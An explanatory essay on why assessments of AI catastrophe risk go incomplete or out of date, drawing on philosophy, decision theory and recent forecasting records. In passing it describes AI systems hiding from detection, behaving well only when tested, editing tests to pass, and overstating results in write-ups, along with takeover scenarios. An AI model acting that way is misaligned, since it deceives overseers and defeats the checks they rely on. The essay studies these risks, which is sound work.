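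They think a biased set of stories would still be useful, because even biased speculation adds scenarios that were missing before. Adding scenarios makes the list more complete, but it doesn't necessarily improve the decisions people make with it. The American planning scenarios also added to what officials had considered, yet 12 of the 15 were about terrorism.

Someone also has to decide when to stop commissioning stories. In the model, another story is worth commissioning as long as its expected benefit is greater than its cost. But that benefit depends on what the story will contain, which nobody knows until somebody has written it.

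Finally, publishing the scenarios could change the danger itself. Terrorists could take ideas from them, and an AI system trying to avoid detection might choose harmful actions that people had not yet imagined, because people would be least prepared for those. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though outsiders would then be unable to criticise them. They also acknowledge that new kinds of risk may appear over time, in which case the number of unimagined scenarios could grow faster than any team of writers could reduce it.

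## How a technology changes what can happen

Suppose that in 1930 analysts had listed every way people could destroy a city. The list would not have included atomic bombs, because nobody could build one. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi produced the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and less than three years later an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. By then the list would have been out of date, even though it was complete when the analysts wrote it.

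People's knowledge and abilities changed between 1930 and 1945, while the laws of physics stayed the same. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that nobody can anticipate all such changes. If they are right, even a complete list of the ways today's AI systems could cause a disaster would soon become incomplete.

### Popper on future discoveries

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking the belief, which he attributed especially to Marxists, that laws of history allow people to foretell what will become of society. His argument has two premises:

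1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Most of the dispute concerns the second premise. Popper defended it by arguing that anyone who predicted a discovery in full would already have made it. naimisha_forest's blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of the internet. If somebody in 1957 had clearly understood how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 and not a future discovery. Popper also believed he could prove that no "scientific predictor", whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results. One predictor might still foresee another's results, as a teacher knows what a pupil will find at the end of an exercise, but humanity as a whole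 has no more knowledgeable predictor to consult.

Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought this was possible only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and that modern society is none of these. He considered most scientific predictions conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". For example, an engineer can say that a bridge will collapse under a certain load without knowing whether it will ever carry that load.

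Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody can have it now, but this doesn't show that there will be any. The article accepts that the past is full of discoveries nobody anticipated and says more are likely. The premise therefore rests on experience, which is very good evidence but not the strict logical proof that Popper claimed to have. His first premise is also a general claim about how history works. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper against some critics but concludes that the argument depends on a weak form of historicism.

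People can also foresee a discovery in outline. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people correctly predicted television without knowing how to build it. Someone could similarly be right that AI will cause a disaster without knowing how it will happen.

Popper said his argument applied only to the extent that new knowledge influences events. The argument covers most pathways to an AI disaster, because they depend on what future systems can do and on what people and machines will have discovered by then. It does not cover upper bounds that follow from known physical laws, such as the most water a reservoir can release.

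### The uses of a screwdriver

The biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that even a full description of an object would not tell anyone everything it could be used for. Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, asks whether anybody can name all the uses of a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Someone could tie it to a stick to spear fish, and then rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. He argues as follows:

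1. The number of uses of a screwdriver is indefinite.
2. The uses have no natural order, unlike the whole numbers.
3. Therefore no procedure can list all the uses, and in general none can search for a new one.

Renting out the spear depends on fish, customers and the custom of paying rent, and nobody would learn about these by examining the screwdriver. Knowing one use of an object doesn't reveal the next one either. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition*, a 2024 paper that repeats the argument, gives the example of an engine block used as a paperweight. Nobody could deduce from that use that the block can also crack open coconuts.

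New things also make further things possible. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) give the example of the swim bladder, an air-filled organ that helps fish control their depth and that, on their account, evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Once it existed, other organisms could live in it, and nobody could have described that habitat in advance. Kauffman calls whatever the present makes possible next the "adjacent possible". Each step into it changes which steps are possible next. He thinks the same is true of the economy, where cars made motels and traffic jams possible.

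AI developers have this problem when they release a system. Carpenter and colleagues quote a warning that users might find applications for a model, or ways of prompting it, that nobody foresaw before its release. They also discuss a RAND exercise published in 2024, in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to the plans. But the exercise could test only the uses its participants thought of at the time, and Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later have settled on a deadlier weapon or found other harmful uses for the model.

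*Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) distinguishes novelties that fit into an existing model from those that require a new one. For example, planners who have sorted scenarios by whether somebody intends the harm can easily add a new kind of deliberate attack to an existing category. They may need a new distinction for harm that comes from thousands of AI systems interacting, with no single system at fault.

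### Impossible or only impractical

Kauffman's conclusion does not follow from his two premises. A computer could list every possible string of letters and spaces from shortest to longest, with strings of the same length in alphabetical order. The list would eventually include every use of a screwdriver that somebody could describe in English, even though the uses themselves have no natural order.

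The list would be useless in practice. There are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 letters and spaces, and nearly all are nonsense. Someone would still have to find the sentences that describe something workable, which takes knowledge of the world and often an experiment. Some sentences would also rely on ideas that no reader yet had. Kauffman makes a similar point about biology, noting that the universe has had far too little time to make every possible protein of 200 amino acids even once. The obstacle is practical, but it is too large for faster computers to remove.

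People can't list every use of a screwdriver, but they still find new ones all the time. This counts against an argument in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) that because uses can't be listed, only living things can exploit new ones, and AI built from algorithms could therefore never reach general intelligence. *CreativityBench* (2026) now tests how well AI agents find new uses for familiar tools. One of its prompts calls for six different uses of a single part of an object, one normal and five for emergencies, with the conditions under which each would fail. If AI systems become good at this, people will learn of new uses faster, including harmful ones, and lists of uses will go out of date sooner.

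An incomplete list of possibilities can still be useful for a while. *Computability, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem, and an inherent limit* (2011) explains that most evolutionary theory considers only a small part of the space of possible genotypes. This approach can work well for short-term predictions, but it must eventually fail if evolution keeps producing new possibilities. By the same reasoning, an assessment of an AI system might be good enough for the next three months but badly out of date after three years.

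### Adding an outcome to the calculation

The usual theory of learning from evidence works by elimination. A detective with five suspects who learns that one has an alibi divides that suspect's probability among the other four. The theory has no rule for adding a sixth suspect the detective had never heard of.

Karni and Vierø (2010) propose such a rule in *Reverse Bayesianism*. They describe a situation by the acts people can take and the consequences those acts could have. A "state" specifies one consequence for every act, so *m* acts and *n* consequences give *n*ᵐ conceivable states. With ten acts and five consequences, there are about 9.8 million states, and a sixth consequence raises the total to about 60 million.

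Karni and Vierø distinguish three kinds of discovery. People may learn of a new consequence, as Europeans did when syphilis appeared after the voyages to America. They may learn of a new act, such as setting off a nuclear chain reaction, even if its consequence (an explosion) is familiar. Or they may learn that a known act can lead to a known consequence, as when doctors discovered that leaving water standing near patients could spread yellow fever.

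Under their rule, the new possibility takes its probability from all the old ones in proportion, so the old ones keep the same odds relative to one another. If *P* stands for the probabilities before the discovery, *P*⁺ for those after it, and *s* and *t* are any two of the old possibilities, then

*P*⁺(*s*) / *P*⁺(*t*) = *P*(*s*) / *P*(*t*)

For example, an analyst might think that an AI system has a 0.9 chance of causing no loss over a year and a 0.1 chance of causing a loss of 100. The expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. She then learns that the system could also cause a loss of 10,000, and she gives this a probability of 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the old outcomes, so she multiplies each of their probabilities by 0.8:

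0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

No loss is still nine times as likely as a loss of 100. But the expected loss is now

(0.72 × 0) + (0.08 × 100) + (0.2 × 10,000) = 8 + 2,000 = 2,008

It has grown about two hundredfold, and nearly all of the increase comes from the analyst's choice of 0.2. Other choices would have given very different results.

| Probability of the new outcome | Probability of no loss | Probability of losing 100 | Expected loss |
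|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 2,008 |
| 0.01 | 0.891 | 0.099 | 109.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.89991 | 0.09999 | about 11 |

The largest listed loss is 10,000 in every row, however small the probability.

The theory doesn't supply the 0.2. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that the ordinary theory doesn't supply its starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help the analyst. She can gradually correct a poor estimate of how often a common machine breaks down by using records of breakdowns, but she can't wait for records of a catastrophe.

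Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) show in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that if the consequences of different acts are statistically independent, she can work out all the other probabilities once she also knows the probability of each newly discovered result. In their example, whether gas drilling contaminates groundwater probably has no bearing on whether imported liquefied gas catches fire. By contrast, the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex are related, because both depend on how common the virus is. AI risks will often be related too. If a hundred companies use the same model, a single flaw in it could cause failures at all of them.

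A person may also suspect that she will discover something she can't yet imagine. Karni and Vierø (2014) model how likely she thinks such a discovery is and how good or bad she expects it to be. They infer both from her choices, such as how much she would pay to avoid the unknown. The second quantity adds a measure of damage to the residual category "other", which previously had only a probability. However, these figures measure how much the unknown worries her, and she could be far too worried or not worried enough.

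### When the old odds should change

Keeping the old odds can be a mistake, even though it seems cautious. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine a man whose partner claims to be working late. He then sees her enter his best friend's house and concludes they are having an affair. Another friend suggests they might be planning a surprise birthday party for him, which had not occurred to him. An affair should now seem less likely relative to an innocent friendship, because the party explains what he saw. Karni and Vierø's rule would leave those odds unchanged.

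The same can happen when someone notices a new distinction within the old possibilities. In another of their examples, a person wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. She then realises its language might be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner prefers simple films, and she associates simple language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before, even though she hasn't thought of any new kind of film.

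An AI developer could easily be in this position. Suppose a system passes many safety tests, and the developer considers it nine times as likely to be harmless as to cause a moderate loss. The developer then learns that a system might behave well only when it recognises a test. This adds a new danger and also weakens the evidence that the system is harmless. The nine-to-one odds depended on those tests, so they should fall too.

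Suppose the developer's probabilities become 0.6 for no loss, 0.2 for a loss of 100 and 0.2 for a loss of 10,000. The expected loss is 20 + 2,000 = 2,020, barely different from the 2,008 under Karni and Vierø's rule. The developer would gain much more by improving the estimate for the new outcome than by adjusting the old odds. The opposite is true if the new outcome is very unlikely. If the loss of 10,000 has a probability of 0.0001, the expected loss is about 11 with the old odds and about 26 with odds of three to one.

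Defenders of the rule can say that people in these examples learn in two stages. They first become aware of a possibility without changing the old odds, then revise those odds by treating it as evidence. Steele and Stefánsson think this second stage is artificial, because nothing new happens to prompt it. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes a different pair of stages, in which a person first revises the set of possibilities she is considering and then extends her beliefs to cover the revised set. He argues that philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can say which rule should govern the second.

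Some experimental evidence is consistent with people keeping the old odds, according to Chakravarty and colleagues, but this doesn't show that they should. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that keeping the old odds is sound only when the new possibility has no bearing on which of the old possibilities is more likely.

They also doubt that a residual category, such as "none of the above", solves the problem. To define it, a person would seem to need some idea of the whole set of possibilities, which somebody who is unaware of part of the set does not have. They accept that people can use such vague entries, but they see no reason why rationality should require it.

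### What no program can check

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and his colleagues argue that there can be no general method for checking directly whether an AI system is dangerous. Such a method might have removed the need to list dangers. Their argument builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever.

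Suppose there were a perfect harm checker, which could always determine whether a program would harm people. For any program *P*, we could write a second program in two parts. The first part simulates *P* harmlessly. If the simulation finishes, the second part does something that everyone agrees is harmful. The new program therefore causes harm if *P* finishes, and causes none if *P* runs for ever. We could then find out whether *P* finishes by running the harm checker on the new program. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

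This is a strict impossibility, unlike Kauffman's, but it rules out only a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. It can still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. A program that adds two numbers, shows the answer and stops will certainly finish.

Engineers can also restrict the programs they accept. If the rules require every program to stop after a million steps, every accepted program is certain to finish. A checker can reject any program that it can't prove safe. It will reject some harmless programs, but it will not approve a harmful one, provided its definition of harm is right. Turing's result doesn't rule this out, because such a checker can leave some programs undecided.

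Real computers have limited memory, which also weakens the argument in principle. A program with 100 bits of memory and no outside input has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰. It must either finish or return to an earlier state and repeat forever, so running it long enough would show which. At a billion steps a second, this might take 40 trillion years. Determining whether a large program finishes can therefore be impossible in practice even when it is mathematically possible.

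The argument applies to all software. Nobody can write a perfect harm checker for spreadsheets with unlimited memory either, but people don't usually conclude that the dangers of spreadsheets are unknowable. The greater difficulty with advanced AI is defining harm and describing the world the system acts in. Whether a chemical recipe is harmful depends on who reads it and what they have in the laboratory, so a proof about the program alone would not show whether its output is harmful.

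### Predicting the result without the moves

Another argument is about systems more capable than the people trying to predict them. The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would make existing models of the future useless. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses chess to explain part of the problem. Anyone who could predict every move of a champion chess program could play as well as the program by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all.

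A weaker player can still predict some of them. When only one legal move will get a grandmaster's king out of check, a beginner who knows the rules can predict it. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, a forum post, goes further than Yudkowsky's argument allows. It argues that a less intelligent agent can't predict a sufficiently more intelligent one because it has a worse model of the world. But a model can be worse overall and still be right about a particular question.

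Yudkowsky also points out that a weak player facing a champion program can be almost certain that the program will win, even without being able to foresee its next move. In the same way, people might predict the result of a conflict with a much more capable AI system without knowing how the system would bring it about.

The prediction is safe for chess because the rules allow only a win, a loss or a draw, we know the program is designed to win, and it has a long record of beating strong players.

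The outcomes of AI systems acting in the world are less certain. No rulebook lists the possible results, a system's goals may be unclear even to its developers, and no system has a record of taking control of a civilisation. The chess example therefore supports only a conditional prediction, of the kind Popper considered normal in science: if a system is far more capable than humanity and has both a goal that conflicts with human survival and the means to act on it, people will probably lose. Most of the disagreement about AI is over whether those conditions will hold. For a similar reason, the forum post turns from predicting actions to predicting goals, although it says that doing so precisely enough will also become harder as systems become more intelligent.

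Chess also shows that capability has limits. A player with only a king left can't checkmate anyone, however brilliant, and the opponent can know this without predicting any moves. The claim that a system without plutonium can't build a plutonium bomb is a similar exclusion argument. But in chess all the pieces are on the board, while a capable AI system might obtain resources that nobody knew it could reach.

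Outcome classes seem to change much more slowly than pathways. The list of possible results of a chess game has changed little over several centuries, even though players have discovered many new openings. Human extinction was possible long before computers existed. A new weapon or form of persuasion may create another pathway to extinction without changing the outcome class.

But technology can also add new classes of outcome. People could not permanently lose control to machines until machines could run things, and a future full of suffering artificial minds was not possible before anyone could make such minds (if anyone can). In 1800, someone listing humanity's worst possible fates would probably have included extinction but omitted both of these.

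People can use a stable class to understand what is at stake and to justify general precautions, such as building shelters or keeping important systems under human control. Like the residual category, it doesn't identify which fault engineers should repair. It also doesn't give a probability, because a new pathway can make extinction far more likely without changing its entry on the list.

### How people respond

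People read assessments and act on them, so an assessment can change the danger it describes. Popper called this the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that came true partly because it led Oedipus's father to abandon him. The arguments so far leave out this effect by treating the forecaster as an outside observer.

Forecasts can also lead people to prevent what was predicted. In the 1990s, experts warned that computers that stored the year as two digits might fail in January 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. People still disagree about how much the repairs prevented and how much the experts exaggerated, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning.

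A forecaster can sometimes account for how people will respond to a forecast. Suppose an AI disaster has a 12% probability if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that lower the probability by half a point. A published forecast of 12% would then be too high, because the precautions would lower the probability to 6%. A forecast of 8% would be correct, because it would lower the probability by four points, to 8%.

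But no published forecast will be right if the response to it is abrupt. Suppose instead that the danger is 12% without a ban and 2% with one, and that governments would ban the technology only if the forecast reached 10%. Any forecast of 10% or more would then bring about the ban and prove too high, while any lower forecast would leave the danger at 12% and prove too low. The forecaster could still publish both conditional forecasts, one with a ban and one without, which are more useful to a government than a single number.

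An assessment that an AI system is safe can become wrong because people believe it. If a company announces that its system is safe, customers may give the system more responsibility than the company tested it for.

Technology can improve defences as well as attacks. An AI system that finds weaknesses in software can help a criminal break in, but it can also help the owner repair them first. Once a weakness is repaired, no attacker can use it, however capable. Governments could also restrict the greenhouse gases in the extinction scenario RAND describes, which would make it harder to carry out. A list of new threats that leaves out new defences will therefore overstate the danger. But defences may not keep pace with attacks, because an attacker may need only one weakness, and it can take years to replace old equipment or distribute a vaccine.

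New knowledge can also remove a danger that people had accepted. Karni and Vierø describe how French doctors in Panama, during France's attempt to build a canal, stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls, so the doctors were helping to spread the disease. Once people understood this connection, the Americans eradicated the disease there and removed a major obstacle to building the canal.

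In Karni and Vierø's model, ruling out an outcome reverses the calculation for adding one. If engineers make the loss of 10,000 impossible and nothing else changes, its probability of 0.2 is divided among the other outcomes in proportion to their current probabilities. Those probabilities return to 0.9 and 0.1, the expected loss falls from 2,008 to 10, and the largest listed loss falls from 10,000 to 100. The worst case can therefore improve over time, although someone has to show that the danger is gone.

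The French doctors had meant the bowls of water as protection. Popper's remedy for mistakes like this was "piecemeal social engineering", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as pursuing one specific goal at a time, so that people can notice unintended harm and correct it. This suits a technology whose effects nobody can fully predict, and many AI failures are small enough to learn from. But people could not correct a mistake that caused extinction or a permanent loss of control.

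## How quickly assessments of AI have gone out of date

If an engineer expects a dam to fail around 2060 and it fails in 2030, she has made an error of timing. If she expects a flood one metre deep and it reaches three metres, she has made an error of magnitude. If she never considered that the flood could break open the tanks at a chemical works downstream, she has made an error of omission. Only the error of omission shows that her list of possible outcomes was incomplete.

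Predictions about AI have often been wrong, but many of them described events quite accurately and missed only the timing or magnitude. The failures therefore don't prove that nobody can foresee what AI will do, though people sometimes treat them as proof. Errors of timing or magnitude can still be dangerous, because a government that expects a danger in 2060 may not be ready for it in 2030.

### Forecasts that were too slow

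Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions.

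Four of these questions were about AI progress. Three covered the best scores that AI systems would reach on standard tests, and the fourth was when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual results.

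| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A single surprise would prove little, because an event with a probability of 10% should happen one time in ten. If the four results had been unrelated, the chance of all four would have been about one in 500 on the experts' figures and one in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. Better language models helped with all four, so the forecasts were less wrong than these odds imply, but both groups clearly expected slower progress.

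The superforecasters also gave a much lower probability to human extinction from AI by 2100, with a median of 0.38% against the experts' 3%, according to Longterm Wiki. The experts' greater accuracy on four questions about test scores is weak evidence that their extinction estimate is also closer to the truth, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

In January 2025 Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, on which the best AI system scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. The newer model could use software tools, which probably accounts for part of the gain. *Humanity's Last Exam* had predicted fast progress and said that models might pass 50% by the end of 2025.

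A forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra went out of date after seven weeks. On 14 January 2026, she predicted the length of the software tasks that the best AI systems would complete about half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long each task would take a human expert. At the time, the best model could do tasks of about five hours. That figure had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied slightly under 20 hours by December. Cotra predicted 24 hours in case progress had recently become faster, and she gave only a 20% chance that the figure would exceed about 40 hours.

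In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The 12-hour measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours. The model could do 14 of them at least some of the time.

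### How AI 2027 was graded

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*. In this scenario, AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and by the end of that year they are far better than people at every kind of intellectual work.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions its AI 2027 scenario had made for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress at between 58% and 66% of the predicted rate. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, with a median of 84%, but the project thought this a worse measure. One surprise was slower progress than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems repair faults in real software. The scenario had predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025.

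At 65% of the predicted rate, events that the scenario put 21 months away would be about 32 months away (21 ÷ 0.65). The period that the scenario placed in 2027 would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Adjusting also for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff moved the estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The grade may have been too harsh. According to a later comment on the AI Futures Project blog, the authors had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, because a study that found AI tools slowing programmers down had not yet appeared. This high starting figure made progress during the year look smaller.

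By November 2026 some people thought that progress was ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put it several months ahead. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This doesn't necessarily contradict the February grade, which covered many predictions for 2025, because Mowshowitz relied on evidence about a later period at one company, including its unreleased models. But anyone who had used the February grade to put off preparations until 2029 would have had good reason to reconsider nine months later.

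### Anthropic's risk reports

That evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In 2026 it reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company estimates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe.

In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion, partly because of evidence that appeared later, but found the argument inadequate. The company had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. *AI 2027* had described such a speed-up ten months before the report. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

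Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models up to mid-July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by then the company had raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that an AI system acts on goals its developers did not intend.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version that METR read, the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two. It considered this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR used the company's figures to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement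 was therefore literally true of that indicator, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

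On 5 November METR published its own estimate. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees at Anthropic. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI.

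Part of the evidence was an index combining scores from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors' are. Outsiders can't examine most of the other evidence, because Anthropic removed a majority of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said that the details could help other developers go faster.

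This is the clearest case of a formal AI risk assessment becoming outdated within months. But not all of the gap arose between August and November, because METR thought the August wording was already too weak when Anthropic wrote it. The report identified the right development but understated its size.

Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which seems hard to reconcile with a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how both figures could be roughly right. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. AI improves through better methods and through more computing power for training. If each had contributed half of the old progress and only the methods sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

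0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2

Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast. This takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, making methods improve *k* times as fast requires *k*² times as much work, or four to nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, so she suggests about ten times as much work. The estimate depends heavily on these assumptions, and a poll about how productive people feel is weak support for it.

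If models improve twice as fast, an assessment that used to stay accurate for a year might last six months. It may also be harder to tell when an assessment is out of date. By August, Anthropic's clearest tests could no longer detect improvements because the models already scored near the top, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in measuring publicly available models.

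### Weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) explains that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public, and they are keeping their methods secret. Both had planned to replace the affected cryptography in their own systems over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

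Risk lists had long included the failure of widely used encryption. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the main systems for exchanging secret keys. The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for replacements in 2016. The replacements were meant to protect against quantum computers, but they rest on different mathematics and don't share the new weaknesses, so they also protect against another route to the same failure.

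AI was a less familiar cause, though not an unknown one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which had appeared on 28 July, described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The next day Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought AI had become good at breaking codes at an ideal time, while the world was already changing its cryptography. Green made an exception for the case where AI undermined "all of our hard problems altogether".

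Lists of AI dangers, including the four classes used by Mengesha and colleagues, generally include cyberattacks. That category is broad enough to cover the December discovery, but a planner reading it would probably think of faults in particular programs. The owner of a faulty program can repair it, whereas a weakness in the mathematics affects every product that uses it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the August report's subjects as autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. Cryptography has no separate heading, but Anthropic must have known of the possibility, since it had published the HAWK attack about two weeks earlier. At most, some lists omitted a pathway to an outcome that other lists already contained.

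The discovery also shows how a failed search can mislead. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. Suppose a cryptographer thinks there is a 10% chance that an attack exists, and a 90% chance that decades of effort would have found it if it did. The formula for failed searches then lowers the probability of an attack to about 1%. If human experts had only a 30% chance of finding it, the probability falls only to about 7%. Years of failure were weaker evidence against attacks that AI could help people find than against attacks that people could find on their own.

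### Predictions that ran ahead of events

These cases overstate how badly forecasts fail, because several drew attention for being wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review, gives a less selective record. It made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025, and rates 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The report graded its own predictions, but it published all of them in advance.

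Some forecasts overestimated AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of a language model called GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce spam and false news. It released the full version that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Machine-written spam became common some years later, with much better models, so the fear was probably premature rather than baseless.

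There is so far no public record of a biological attack that AI made possible, which is the harm that many recent warnings emphasize. This is evidence against the highest estimates of how often such attacks would happen, but it hardly affects moderate ones. The probability of three years without an attack would be only about 5% if attacks happened once a year on average, and about 86% if they happened once every 20 years.

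AI also remains limited in the area where METR found acceleration. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, each ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the problem.

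METR's estimate and Epoch AI's test are compatible, because a model can help researchers a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people still supply most of the new ideas. METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, and METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it tested in September, could fully automate AI research. But these reassuring results can go out of date as easily as alarming ones, and developers have already built stronger models than the two that did worst.

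Forecasters who correctly predict the technology can also misjudge who will have it. In 2024 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that AI would match human abilities by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* graded eight of the essay's major predictions in mid-2026 and found three on track, one clearly wrong and four still open or too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. An assessment based on that prediction would have underestimated how many people could misuse AI.

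### Warnings without dates

Two warnings from the 1960s have held up better than any of these forecasts. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who give a machine a purpose had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. Developers now regularly see the problem he described, for example when a model that is supposed to fix a program changes the test instead. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines. METR's findings show an early, partial version of this, in which models help people design their successors.

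Wiener and Good described a mechanism but gave no timetable, so their warnings could not be wrong about timing. They were also of little use to anyone deciding what to do in a particular year. Cotra's forecast was far more useful, but it was precise enough to be proved wrong, and this happened within seven weeks.

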